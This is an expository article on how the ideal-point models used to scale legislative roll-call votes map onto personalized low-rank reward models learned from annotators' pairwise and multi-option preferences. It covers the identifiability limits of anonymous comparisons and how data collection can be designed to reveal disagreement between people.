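# Recovering value dimensions from pairwise preferences: lessons from the scaling of roll-call votes

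## How roll-call votes and preference comparisons lead to the same model

A roll call is a vote in a legislature for which the clerk records each member's choice, yea or nay. Political scientists use these records to estimate where legislators stand relative to one another. They treat policies as points in a space with one or a few axes, such as left to right, and give each legislator an ideal point, the position in that space that the legislator likes best. The data are a table of yeas and nays, with a row for each legislator and a column for each roll call. Neither the space nor the points can be observed, so researchers look for positions that would make the recorded votes likely. In *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) placed members of the 106th US House of Representatives on a single axis, and the fitted model classified 89.9% of 444,326 individual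 votes correctly. They measured accuracy on the same votes they had used to fit the model, and lopsided roll calls are easy to classify, but one number per member still accounts for much of the voting.

Developers of language models collect a similar table. They show an annotator a prompt and two responses to it (a response pair), and the annotator picks the better response. They use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores any response, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes reward models as proxy objectives that supply a training signal for goals that are hard to specify directly.

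The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 is the usual way to link scores to choices. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the recorded choices.

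A shared reward model gives each response one score, the same for everybody. That score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, which are some of the items Lambert lists in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. This becomes a problem when people weigh these items differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another who prefers the reverse. A shared reward fitted to both scores the two answers about equally, which suits neither user. It also hides the disagreement from anyone who later inspects the reward model, because a single score cannot distinguish values that a population shares from values that vary within it, as Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting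 Preference Heterogeneity*.

Developers can address this in several ways, most of which have obvious drawbacks. They could group annotators by demographics or personality and train a reward for each group, but Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) object in *LoRe* that this overlooks differences within the groups. Training a separate model for each person typically takes thousands of comparisons per person, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). Developers could also choose the dimensions in advance, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but they would miss whatever else people care about. The remaining option, which roll-call scaling uses, is to estimate a few latent dimensions from the choices themselves and describe each person by their position on each.

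### From squared distance to the probability of a yea

Take one roll call. If the motion passes, policy will sit at a point *a*, the yea position. If it fails, policy will sit at *b*, the nay position, which is often the status quo. A legislator with ideal point *x* gets a utility from each outcome that falls with the square of its distance from *x*, plus some noise for everything that the space leaves out:

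U(yea) = −‖x − a‖² + noise

U(nay) = −‖x − b‖² + noise

The legislator votes yea when U(yea) is larger than U(nay), so only the difference matters. Multiplying out the squares gives

−‖x − a‖² = −x·x + 2a·x − a·a

−‖x − b‖² = −x·x + 2b·x − b·b

The term x·x appears in both lines and drops out when one subtracts them. What remains is linear in *x*:

U(yea) − U(nay) = 2(a − b)·x − (a·a − b·b) + noise

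Now divide by σⱼ, the scale of the noise on roll call *j*, and write β = 2(a − b)/σⱼ and α = (a·a − b·b)/σⱼ. The probability of a yea is

P(yea) = F(β·x − α)

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise. Clinton and colleagues use normal noise, which makes F the normal curve and the model a probit. Extreme-value noise makes F the logistic function instead, the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model.

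A small example shows how the formula behaves. Let the single axis be public spending, with the bill at 1, the status quo at 0 and σⱼ = 1. Then β = 2 and α = 1. A legislator at 0.5 is equally far from both outcomes and votes yea half the time. With logistic noise, a legislator sitting exactly on the bill, at 1, votes yea with probability 73%, and one at 2 does so with probability 95%. The legislator at 2 is farther from the bill and yet more certain to support it, because the status quo is so much worse. (Under other utility curves, such as the bell-shaped one in the NOMINATE programs, this certainty fades far from both positions.)

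At most, β and α can be estimated from the votes, and they do not determine *a* and *b*. If the bill moves to 2, the status quo moves to −1, and the noise becomes three times as large, then β = 2 × 3/3 = 2 and α = (4 − 1)/3 = 1, as before. A drastic bill on which members vote erratically therefore produces the same votes as a modest bill on which they vote steadily. Assuming equal noise on all roll calls would rule this out, but that assumption cannot be checked from the votes. With two or more axes, even equal noise is not enough to determine the positions. If the yea position moves from (1, 0) to (1, 5) and the nay position from (0, 0) to (0, 5), neither β nor α changes.

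The model still recovers the set of points where β·x = α, at which a legislator is indifferent between yea and nay. This set is a point on one axis, a line in a plane and a hyperplane in general. Jackman (2001), in *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, calls it the "indifference hyperplane", the set of points equidistant from the yea and nay positions. The model also recovers how sharply support changes across the hyperplane, which is given by the length of β. A vote with β near zero splits the chamber in a way unrelated to the latent dimensions, while a long β along one axis means that the vote separates legislators strongly on that axis. β is therefore the vote's discrimination vector. Jackman shows that it plays the same role as factor loadings in factor analysis, so researchers can interpret a dimension by looking at the votes with large entries on it.

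The formula is also the two-parameter item-response model that psychologists use for exams, with ability in place of *x* and with α as the difficulty of a question. The models match even though more ability always helps with an exam question, while a legislator can find a policy too far left or too far right. This is because a roll call offers only two outcomes, and being closer to one of them means being on its side of the midpoint. Poole, in *The Evolving Influence of Psychometrics in Political Science*, credits the political scientist Herbert Weisberg with working out in 1968 that the ideal-point and exam accounts are observationally equivalent for yes-or-no votes in a parliament.

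### From an embedding difference to a choice between responses

In the reward-model version, a neural network turns the text of a prompt *p* and a response *y* into an embedding e(p, y), a list of numbers that encodes their content. Eldagla and colleagues use 4,096-entry embeddings from an existing reward model, whose weights they leave frozen.

An ordinary reward model with a linear last layer multiplies this list by one fixed vector to get one score. The low-rank personal reward model uses K vectors, the columns of a matrix V, and so produces K scores for each response. K, the rank, is the number of latent dimensions, and it is small: Eldagla and colleagues try values from 1 to 20. All annotators share V. Annotator *u* has a personal list of K weights, w_u, and a personal reward

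r_u(p, y) = e(p, y)·V w_u

The Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two rewards. Since the reward is linear in the embedding, the difference in rewards is the reward of the difference. Write Δ for the embedding of response A minus the embedding of response B. Then

P(annotator u prefers A to B) = σ(Δ·V w_u)

The annotator's personal direction, V w_u, is the direction in embedding space in which responses get better for that person. Eldagla and colleagues split the weights into a part w̄ common to everyone and a departure δ_u, so that w_u = w̄ + δ_u. The shared direction is then V w̄, and setting every δ_u to zero gives an ordinary reward model, which assigns each response the same score for every annotator.

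The model can now handle the case of the formal and the casual answer with K = 1. Suppose the single column of V measures formality and the formal answer scores 1.5 higher on it. An annotator with weight 1 then prefers the formal answer with probability 82%, and one with weight −1 does so with probability 18%. A shared score would have to predict about 50% for both.

This works only if weights can be negative, and not every version of the model allows that. Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so two people with opposite tastes need two columns, one the reverse of the other. Eldagla and colleagues showed the effect with 60 artificial personas whose tastes they had set in advance. With one column, the non-negative version had a held-out accuracy (the share of correct predictions among choices not used in fitting) of 51%, about chance, while their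 own version, which allows negative weights, reached 89%. With two columns, the non-negative version was as accurate as theirs.

Sharing V also means that, for a new annotator, V can be held fixed and only the K weights estimated. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 well-chosen comparisons are enough to do this. This approach assumes that people's preferences vary along a few common dimensions, and no choice of weights can represent an annotator whose preferences lie outside the span of V.

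### The correspondence and its two gaps

| Roll-call scaling | Reward modeling |
|---|---|
| Legislator | Annotator u |
| Roll call, yea against nay | Response pair, A against B |
| Ideal point x | Weights w_u |
| Discrimination vector β | Embedding difference times V, that is VᵀΔ |
| Intercept α | No free parameter; the shared direction fills the role |
| F, normal or logistic | σ, logistic |

Shenfeld and colleagues write their data in a form familiar to political scientists, as a matrix of zeros and ones with users as rows and response pairs as columns. The probability that an entry is one is the logistic function of the dot product of a user vector and a pair vector.

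The row for α lists an intercept, which appears in the reward formula when w_u is written as w̄ + δ_u. The expression inside σ then becomes VᵀΔ·δ_u + Δ·V w̄. The last term is the same for every annotator who judges the pair, just as α is the same for every legislator who votes on the bill. It measures how much better A is than B by common agreement. The reward model is therefore a roll-call model in which δ_u is the person's position. Its intercept has to follow from the text through the shared direction V w̄, whereas α can take any value that fits the votes.

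That constraint is one sign of a larger difference, which is that the reward model uses the response texts, while the classical roll-call model ignores the text of a bill and estimates β and α for each roll call from the votes alone. With *n* legislators, *m* roll calls and *d* dimensions, the roll-call model has nd + m(d + 1) unknowns. Clinton and colleagues count 1,168 for one dimension and 1,802 for two in the 105th Senate, which had 100 members and 534 non-unanimous roll calls. Each further roll call adds d + 1 unknowns and a hundred votes from which to estimate them. A further response pair adds no unknowns to the reward model, because the pair's discrimination vector is the product of V and an embedding difference computed from the texts. With 4,096-entry embeddings and K = 8, V has 32,768 entries regardless of the number of pairs.

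Reward modelers cannot fit a free parameter for each response because there are too many possible responses. Bose and colleagues note that the number of possible texts grows as the vocabulary size (32,000 tokens or more) raised to the power of the text length (2,048 tokens or more). A reward model that could score only responses people had already judged would also be useless for training.

Political scientists and computer scientists have built roll-call models that use the text of bills, so the contrast is more a matter of habit than of principle. The classical model needs several observed votes on a bill before it can estimate the bill's parameters. Gerrish and Blei explain this limitation in *The Ideal Point Topic Model* and get around it by predicting the parameters from the topics in the bill's text. The model in *An Embedding Model for Predicting Roll-Call Votes* (Kraft, Jain and Rush,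 2016) is even closer to the personal reward model. It averages the embeddings of the words in a bill, maps the average through a matrix into a ten-dimensional space, takes the product with a vector for each member of Congress and passes the result through the logistic function. Across six Congresses, it correctly predicted 90.6% of votes on bills not used in training, compared with 84.5% for a baseline that always predicts yea. With one dimension instead of ten, its accuracy was 83.1%, below the baseline.

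Computing the item parameters from text limits which disagreements the model can capture. A freely estimated β can pick up any pattern by which a vote divides the chamber, including one caused by a deal between party leaders that does not appear in the bill, while VᵀΔ can reflect only what the embedding encodes. If annotators disagree over something that the network does not represent in a usable form, the fitted dimensions will miss it, and from the fit alone this would look much like agreement.

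The other gap is in how many items people judge in common. In a legislature, nearly everyone votes on nearly everything. The data for the 106th House contain about 414 votes per roll call in a chamber of 435 seats. Each annotator, however, sees a small fraction of the response pairs, and two annotators may have no pair in common. In roll-call research, the extreme form of this problem occurs with legislatures that share no members. Poole, Lewis and colleagues, in *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, give the example of combining the 1st Senate with the 109th, where the votes contain no information for placing the two groups in one space. In reward modeling, the shared matrix V connects annotators even when they have no pairs in common. If one annotator consistently picks the formal letter and another consistently picks the casual poem, the model can place them at opposite ends of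 a formality dimension although they never judged the same pair. But this comparison depends on the embedding representing formality the same way in letters and poems. Comparing two senators who vote on the same bill requires no such assumption, so real disagreement is harder to establish when annotators share few pairs.

### How ideal points reached reward modeling

Both lines of work go back to the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment. Thurstone asked people to compare items two at a time and assumed that each item calls up a momentary value, normally distributed around its true place on a scale. Poole explains that averaging over a group of people then recovers the scale. This method treats people as interchangeable and differences between their answers as noise, as does a reward model with one score per response.

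In work published from 1950 onward, Clyde Coombs, a student of Thurstone's, proposed that each person has an ideal point on the same scale as the items and ranks the items by their distance from it. If the scale were a string picked up at someone's ideal point, so that both sides hung down together, the items would appear from top to bottom in that person's order of preference. The researcher has only these orders and must unfold the string to recover the scale, so Coombs called the method unfolding.

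Duncan MacRae brought these tools to Congress in 1958. Poole credits him with proposing the full spatial model, which gives each legislator an ideal point and each roll call two policy positions, and has no doubt that MacRae would have estimated it if the computers of the 1950s had been powerful enough. Poole and Howard Rosenthal estimated it in 1985 with a program called NOMINATE, which combines the spatial model with the random utility theory of choice from economics. The program alternates between estimating the roll calls with the legislators held fixed and estimating the legislators with the roll calls held fixed, until the estimates converge.

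Clinton and colleagues kept NOMINATE's spatial representation of votes but changed the statistical method. NOMINATE computed its margins of error for legislators as if the roll-call parameters were known exactly, which Poole and Rosenthal admitted was invalid. With quadratic utility, the model takes the item-response form derived above, and a Bayesian simulation can draw many plausible sets of positions and parameters together. The spread of the draws measures the uncertainty in both. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026) still uses this form, applying its logistic version to the 113th and 118th House with a faster estimation method. Researchers have also estimated ideal points from data outside legislatures. The survey by Carroll (2023), in *Ideal Point Estimation*, includes campaign donations and the accounts that people follow on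 Twitter.

Coombs's idea entered reward modeling in 2024, when *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues) treated the Bradley–Terry reward model as an ideal-point model in which a difference in rewards replaces a difference in distances. *PAL* gives each annotator an ideal point that is a weighted mix of K prototypes. One version of the model ranks responses by squared distance from that point. Another takes the product of the response's representation and an ideal point that changes with the prompt. Bose and colleagues showed in 2025 that this second version is a special case of their own low-rank reward, and Shenfeld and colleagues published nearly the same factorization that spring. In November 2026, Eldagla and colleagues introduced the split into shared and personal directions, but they found no reliable gain in prediction from the personal part in two datasets of real annotators.

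## Collecting comparisons that can reveal differences between people

When a personal reward model shows no differences between annotators, either the annotators agree or the data could not have revealed their disagreement. Researchers who study a single legislature have less reason to worry about the second possibility, because every vote is recorded under a member's name and nearly all members vote on the same bills. Developers of reward models choose how to collect comparisons, and under some common designs the differences between people are not identified, meaning that even unlimited comparisons of that kind would not determine them under the model.

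### Anonymous choices

Some public datasets, such as Anthropic's HH dataset, do not show which annotator made each choice. Anthropic collected HH to train a helpful and harmless assistant. It contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose half of the choices on a response pair favor A and half favor B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that would produce this result. In a noisy but uniform population, everyone is torn and picks A half the time. In a split population, half always prefer A and the other half always prefer B. In an indifferent population, nobody has a strict preference, and people pick at random because the interface makes them choose. A developer should average out the noise if the population is uniform,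 personalize if it is split, and ask a better question or accept an abstention if it is indifferent.

To see why the choices cannot tell these populations apart, take one response pair and describe each person by two numbers. The person's lean, m, is the probability of strictly preferring A minus the probability of strictly preferring B, so it runs from −1 to 1. The other number, a, is the probability of having no strict preference. Across the population, μ is the average lean, τ is the variance of the lean between people, and α is the average of a. If people without a strict preference choose by a fair coin, the share of choices for A is

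P(A) = (1 + μ)/2

Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so anonymous forced choices identify only the average lean, μ. The average limits τ and α only loosely (α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²). If 70% of choices favor A, then μ = 0.4, and τ could be 0, if everyone leans towards A to the same degree, or as high as 0.84, if 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B.

Asking some people the same question twice identifies the split population, because its members always repeat their answer, while noisy and indifferent people repeat theirs only half the time. Adding an abstain option identifies the indifferent population. With both changes, the developer can tell all three populations apart.

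| Population | Share choosing A | Same answer when asked twice | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy but uniform (τ = 0, α = 0) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Split (τ = 1, α = 0) | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Indifferent (τ = 0, α = 1) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Real populations are mixtures, and we can calculate τ for them from the repeated answers. If we code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and a person's two answers are independent draws, the expected product of those answers is m². Averaging over people gives μ² + τ, and subtracting μ² leaves τ. Equivalently, two different people's answers disagree more often than one person's two answers do, and the difference between the two rates is τ/2.

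The method's weakest assumption is that an annotator's repeated answers are independent. An annotator who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it to be consistent looks like someone with a firm preference, so a noisy population can look split. Indifferent people may also favor the longer response instead of choosing as if by a fair coin, and then even μ no longer measures what people prefer. Saravanan and colleagues tested their formulas only on synthetic data that satisfied their assumptions, so we don't know how well the method works on real annotators. They also point out that a stable lean may not come from a person's values, since someone who reads the instructions in an unusual way will give the same unusual answer every time.

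Measuring τ separately for every pair would require a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to know, with 95% confidence, on which side of a threshold τ and α lie for one pair, when each is 0.2 away from its threshold. The worst-case guarantee requires about 3,800 repeated judgments, 15,300 anonymous choices and 240 choices with an abstain option. The simulations needed far fewer, 512 anonymous choices plus at most 64 repeated judgments and 64 choices with an abstain option, but that is still a lot for a single pair. In practice, a model has to pool information across pairs, which requires data on how choices on different pairs are related.

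### Why pairs hide correlations and triples show them

People who like one formal answer tend to like other formal answers, and a latent dimension is a pattern of this kind. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a pattern cannot be recovered from pairwise choices without knowing which choices came from the same person. In the paper's model, the utilities that a random person assigns to n responses follow a multivariate normal distribution. Its covariance matrix, Σ, describes whether people who like one response also tend to like another.

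The problem is clearest when every response has a mean utility of zero. The difference between any two utilities is then normal with mean zero, and Σ affects only its variance, so every pair splits 50–50 regardless of Σ.

Allowing the means to differ does not solve the problem. The probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their means divided by the standard deviation of the difference in their utilities, so there are n(n − 1)/2 probabilities for n responses. Once the origin and scale are fixed, the model has n(n − 1)/2 + n − 2 unknowns. Three responses therefore give four unknowns but only three probabilities. With three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances fit the pairwise choices equally well.

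Asking people to pick the best of three responses does solve this problem. Suppose A and B are formal letters that each person likes about equally, C is a casual letter, and people's taste for formality varies around zero. Each pair splits 50–50. When people choose among all three, the half who prefer casual letters pick C, and the other half split between A and B, giving each about 25% of the choices. If the three utilities were independent with equal variances, each letter would get a third. The extra choices for C therefore show that A and B appeal to the same people. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine all the means and covariances, up to the choice of origin and scale.

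They also tested this on synthetic people with zero mean utilities and strongly correlated tastes. A model saw how a person ranked four items and had to predict the person's choice between two others. The version fitted to anonymous pairwise choices was right 50% of the time, and the version fitted to best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. A model that knew which user had given each rating reached 78%, so knowing who chose what was worth about as much as the third option. (That model had ratings to work with, which are richer than comparisons.)

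On real data about films, jokes and sushi, models fitted to best-of-three choices were up to five percentage points more accurate than models fitted to pairwise ones. However, they were at most two points more accurate than a model without correlations, because some items were more popular than others overall. The correlations mattered more for choosing a set of items. Under the model without correlations, the best two-item sushi menu was two kinds of tuna. Under the best-of-three model, sea urchin replaced one of them, because it tends to appeal to people who care less for tuna.

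*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows the same limit in a linear reward model, which is closer to the personal reward model. Suppose half the population has the weights w and the other half has −w. Since σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, every pair splits 50–50, however long w is. The data are therefore the same for two strongly opposed camps, two mildly opposed camps and a population with no preferences.

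One choice per person among three responses is enough to distinguish a population that is indifferent to formality from one that is evenly split over it. Suppose the responses score 1, 0 and −1 on formality. If nobody cares about formality, each response gets a third of the choices. If half the people have weight 2 and the other half have weight −2, the middle response gets only 12%. The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, also requires that the responses vary along every dimension that matters, that the options a person sees do not depend on that person's tastes, and that extreme weights are not too common.

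The third option brought a modest practical gain in a test built to favor it. Each simulated person made one choice, and 60% of the people belonged to one of two exactly opposed personalities. The method sorted people into types and trained a language model for each type. Adding the third option raised accuracy for the opposed personalities from 52% and 55% to 58% for both, but lowered it for the remaining personality from 65% to 63%. When the true types were known, the trained models scored 76% and 77% on the opposed personalities.

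Chidambaram and colleagues call these choices "ternary". *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for comparisons of two responses in which people can declare a tie. That is closer to an abstain option, and it addresses indifference rather than correlation.

Anonymous comparisons do not even determine the average reward. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), one third of people give a long summary a reward of 4 and a medium one a reward of 1, while everyone else gives the long summary 0 and the medium one 1. The long summary has the higher average reward, 1.33 against 1. But under the Bradley–Terry model, 50.3% of choices favor the medium summary, because the probability of a choice cannot exceed 100%, however strong the preference. Correcting for this requires knowing how much the reward difference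 varies between people. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can estimate this variance consistently from anonymous data. M-estimators choose the parameters that minimize average loss, and they include maximum likelihood and most machine learning methods.

### What linking choices to people restores

All of these impossibility results apply to data that doesn't show which choices came from the same person. Recording an anonymous annotator number with each choice is enough to avoid them.

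Suppose each person in the two camps with weights 2 and −2 now judges two pairs, and A scores one point higher than B on formality in both. Each pair still splits 50–50, but 79% of people choose the formal response both times or the casual response both times. If nobody cared about formality, only 50% would. Linking each person's two choices therefore lets us measure the covariance between choices on different pairs, which we need to estimate latent dimensions.

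Shirali and colleagues use linked choices to recover the variance between people that is lost in anonymous data. They train a network to predict the probability that one person makes two given choices, and then enter the same pair twice. If p is the share of the population that chooses A, and J is the probability that one person would choose A both times, then J − p² is the variance of the choice probability between people. The calculation is the same as with repeated labels, but no annotator has to judge a pair twice. However, the network must generalize to a case it has never seen.

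Collecting many choices per person makes it possible to estimate each individual's reward vector as well as the spread across the population. Under the logistic model, the log-odds of a person's choice equal the dot product of their reward vector and the embedding difference, so each pair gives one linear equation. Chidambaram and colleagues show that these equations have a single solution if the person's pairs differ in enough independent directions. They consider this impractical because the number of pairs per person has to grow with the number of parameters. With 4,096-entry embeddings, each person would have to judge each of at least 4,096 pairs repeatedly, because one choice is not enough to estimate a probability.

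The low-rank model avoids most of this burden because everyone shares V, leaving only K weights to estimate per person. Linked choices between two responses can therefore support a personal reward model, despite the theorems about pairwise data. Developers still cannot tell from these choices whether a person was indifferent unless they also offer a tie or an option to abstain.

### Bridging people who judged different items

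Linked choices locate a person relative to the items that person judged. To compare two people, a researcher also needs something that connects their items. Within one chamber, the roll calls provide this connection. Between chambers there may be none, as with the 1st and 109th Senates. Political scientists then look for a bridge, which can be a person who appears in both settings or an item that people in both settings answered.

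Boris Shor and Nolan McCarty built such a bridge in *The Ideological Mapping of American Legislatures* (2011). State legislatures vote on different bills, so their roll calls alone cannot show whether a Republican in one state is more conservative than a Republican in another. But a national survey had put similar policy questions to candidates for state and federal office across the country. When a legislator had answered the survey, Shor and McCarty could use the answers to place that person relative to respondents in other states, and the person's votes to do the same relative to colleagues. On a single axis, two separately estimated scales differ only by a shift and a stretch, so two bridging legislators at different positions would be enough in principle. Researchers use many because every estimated position is uncertain. They also have to assume that people take the same position in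 a survey as on the floor.

Using common items requires a similar assumption. To compare voters with their representatives, some researchers ask voters how they would have voted on bills that Congress decided, then fit one model to the voters' answers and the legislators' votes. This joint scaling assumes that an item has the same α and β for both groups. Jeffrey Lewis and Chris Tausanovitch found that this assumption held up poorly in the data they used. That is not too surprising, because legislators vote with party leaders and the next election in mind, while survey respondents answer after reading a short summary.

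If the survey wording moves the point of indifference on every item by the same distance s, no test could detect it. A voter's probability of saying yes changes from F(βx − α) to F(β(x − s) − α), and the data would be identical if the voters' ideal points were really s lower and the questions were undistorted. A distortion that varies from item to item does leave traces in the data, because no single shift of the voters can account for it.

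Preference datasets often have no items that more than one person judged. PRISM, a public dataset with an emphasis on conversations about values, records the choices of 1,500 people among responses from 21 language models. It links each choice to the person who made it, and part of its sample is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity for the US and the UK. But each prompt has a single annotator, so the classical roll-call model cannot be applied to these data. In Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected at Meta, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

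| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Choices linked to annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

In PRISM, only the response embeddings bridge annotators. Assuming that the embeddings represent a contrast the same way everywhere is the counterpart of assuming equal α and β in a joint scaling. This assumption matters more when people see different material, as they do in PRISM. Annotators write their own prompts, and after the opening turn the responses come from whichever model the annotator preferred at the start. What people judge therefore depends on their interests and tastes.

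This is harmless if the embedding is right, since the model takes into account which responses each person saw, but it can mislead if the embedding is wrong. Suppose that religious annotators ask mostly about faith and secular ones mostly about travel, and that the embedding exaggerates differences in warmth by a factor of two when the topic is faith. If a religious and a secular annotator value warmth equally, the model will give the religious annotator half as much weight on warmth. Their values would then appear to differ when only their topics do. Without common pairs, a developer would struggle to notice this.

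Common pairs let the developer test the model by fitting it to the other data and checking whether people with different weights choose differently when they face the same responses. Ten annotators provide little evidence about a single prompt, because if half of the population would choose a response, the share among ten people has a standard error of 16 percentage points. But the evidence adds up over 2,582 prompts. Embeddings can therefore do most of the linking between people who judged different pairs, but common pairs are still needed to test whether those links are accurate. A sensible design has everyone judge some of the same pairs and lets people write their own prompts for the rest. Community Alignment mixes preset prompts and annotators' own in this way.

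### Only dimensions on which the options differ can appear

Even linked choices on common items reveal nothing about a dimension on which the options never differ. If the yea and nay positions coincide on a dimension in every roll call, the entry of β for that dimension is always zero, and the legislators' positions on it drop out of the model. Legislators could disagree strongly on that dimension without it affecting their votes. Similarly, the entry of VᵀΔ for a dimension is zero when two responses do not differ on it.

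In a legislature, whoever controls the agenda controls these differences. James Snyder argued in *Committee Power, Structure-Induced Equilibria, and Roll Call Votes* (1992) that committees that decide what reaches the floor can make voting look simpler than members' preferences are. Suppose, as an extreme case, that leaders schedule many votes on taxes and none on trade, because trade would split their party. A single axis will then predict the votes very well, but this doesn't show that members think about policy along a single axis.

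The order of votes can also mislead because the usual models estimate each nay position separately, although it is often the last proposal that passed. *Agenda Constrained Legislator Ideal Points and the Spatial Voting Model* (Clinton and Meirowitz, 2001) gives an example from the first US Congress, which debated whether to pay 3%, 4% or 6% interest on the Revolutionary War debt. When the starting rate is 6%, a vote for 4% is a vote to lower the rate if the 3% proposal has failed, but a vote to raise it if the 3% proposal has passed.

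They show that ignoring the order of votes can hide a dimension. Suppose three legislators vote on proposals A, B and C in that order. Legislator 1 supports all three, legislator 2 opposes only B, and legislator 3 supports only C. If the order is ignored, a single axis explains all the votes, with the legislators lined up as 1, 2, 3. But A passed and B failed, so the vote on C was a choice between C and A, and all three legislators preferred C. On a single axis, the votes on A and B imply that A lies between the outermost legislators. Any move away from A would then take policy farther from at least one of them, so they could not all have preferred C. The votes therefore require a second dimension, which an analysis that ignores their order would miss even with more data of the same kind.

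Snyder's result is about votes that never took place, whereas Clinton and Meirowitz set aside how agendas come about and address the misreading of votes that did. Misreading is a smaller problem for reward models, because developers have the text of both responses and need not infer the alternative. Missing votes correspond directly to comparisons that people are never shown, because the language models that write the responses determine which comparisons are possible.

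Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the models offer only secular replies, annotators can choose the kindest or the shortest, but their choices cannot show who wanted a religious one.

To find out how common this is, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses in a local language. One response was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers prepared the other three, placing two at opposite ends of a value dimension and making the third balanced. Most of the prompts covered two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first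 runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

People's average choices were spread over all four combinations of these values in every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of the human scores were at or above the lowest model scores on both dimensions.

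The 41% is only a rough figure. If the prompts were evenly divided among the dimensions, each person's score on a dimension rests on about seven choices, or fewer if the person sometimes picked the default answer, which the main analysis leaves out. If everyone chose at random among the three prepared responses, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the spread is therefore noise, which could be detected by collecting repeated labels.

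The evidence about the models' responses does not have this weakness. Developers usually obtain the options for a comparison by sampling several responses independently, with some randomness in word choice (set by the "temperature"). On average across models, only 15% of sets of four such responses included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that expressed survival values. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, since different words can express the same values.

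Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. They ask one model for four responses at once that "represent diverse values". Coverage of traditional values rose to 60% and of survival values to 53%, although they mention neither in the instruction.

They then tested whether this matters for learning. For prompts from PRISM, GPT-4o acted as an annotator who cares about only one value, choosing the response that better expressed it, and Llama models were trained on its choices. When the responses were sampled independently, the fine-tuned models expressed the value more than the original model did only about half the time, which is chance. The same was true with PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models. With negatively correlated responses from just one model, the figure was around 70–90%. GPT-4o's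 preferences were consistent, so the failure with ordinary sampling came from the responses it had to choose between. GPT-4o also judged the results, so these numbers measure agreement with GPT-4o, but the comparison between sampling methods is fair because the judge was the same throughout.

Community Alignment applies the remedy to human annotators. For the opening turn of each conversation, a model writes three negatively correlated responses, and a default Llama answer is the fourth option. Annotators pick one of the four and continue for two to four turns. They explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, and these explanations may later help researchers work out what a dimension means. Because people choose among four responses, the data also contain the information about correlations that pairs lack, as long as researchers do not break each choice into unrelated pairs.

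The remedy lets whoever writes the instruction set the agenda. A request for diverse values will produce the contrasts that the model associates with values, and perhaps few differences in humor or in willingness to contradict the user. It also makes some contrasts far more common than they are in ordinary use. When people disagree, even a single reward shared by everyone depends on how often each option appears. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions and calculated how a shared reward would rank the answers. Changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons, without removing any, could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

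## Choosing how position turns into choice

Even when the comparisons cover everything people disagree about, placing people on an axis requires a researcher to assume a rule that turns a person's position into a probability of choosing each option. Different rules can produce different positions from the same choices.

The personal reward model uses a linear rule. A person's weight on a trait is positive or negative, so that person always wants more of the trait or always wants less. Under a distance rule, each person has a favorite amount and likes a response less the farther it is from that amount.

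### One trait and three responses

Suppose that three responses differ only in length, at 100, 200 and 300 words, and write their lengths as L = 1, 2 and 3. Under the linear rule, a person's reward is wL. Under the distance rule, it is −(L − x)², where x is the person's ideal length. The Bradley–Terry model then gives these probabilities:

| Person | 200 words over 100 | 200 words over 300 | 100 words over 300 |
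|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, w = 1 | 73% | 27% | 12% |
| Linear, w = −1 | 27% | 73% | 88% |
| Linear, w = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Distance, x = 1 | 27% | 95% | 98% |
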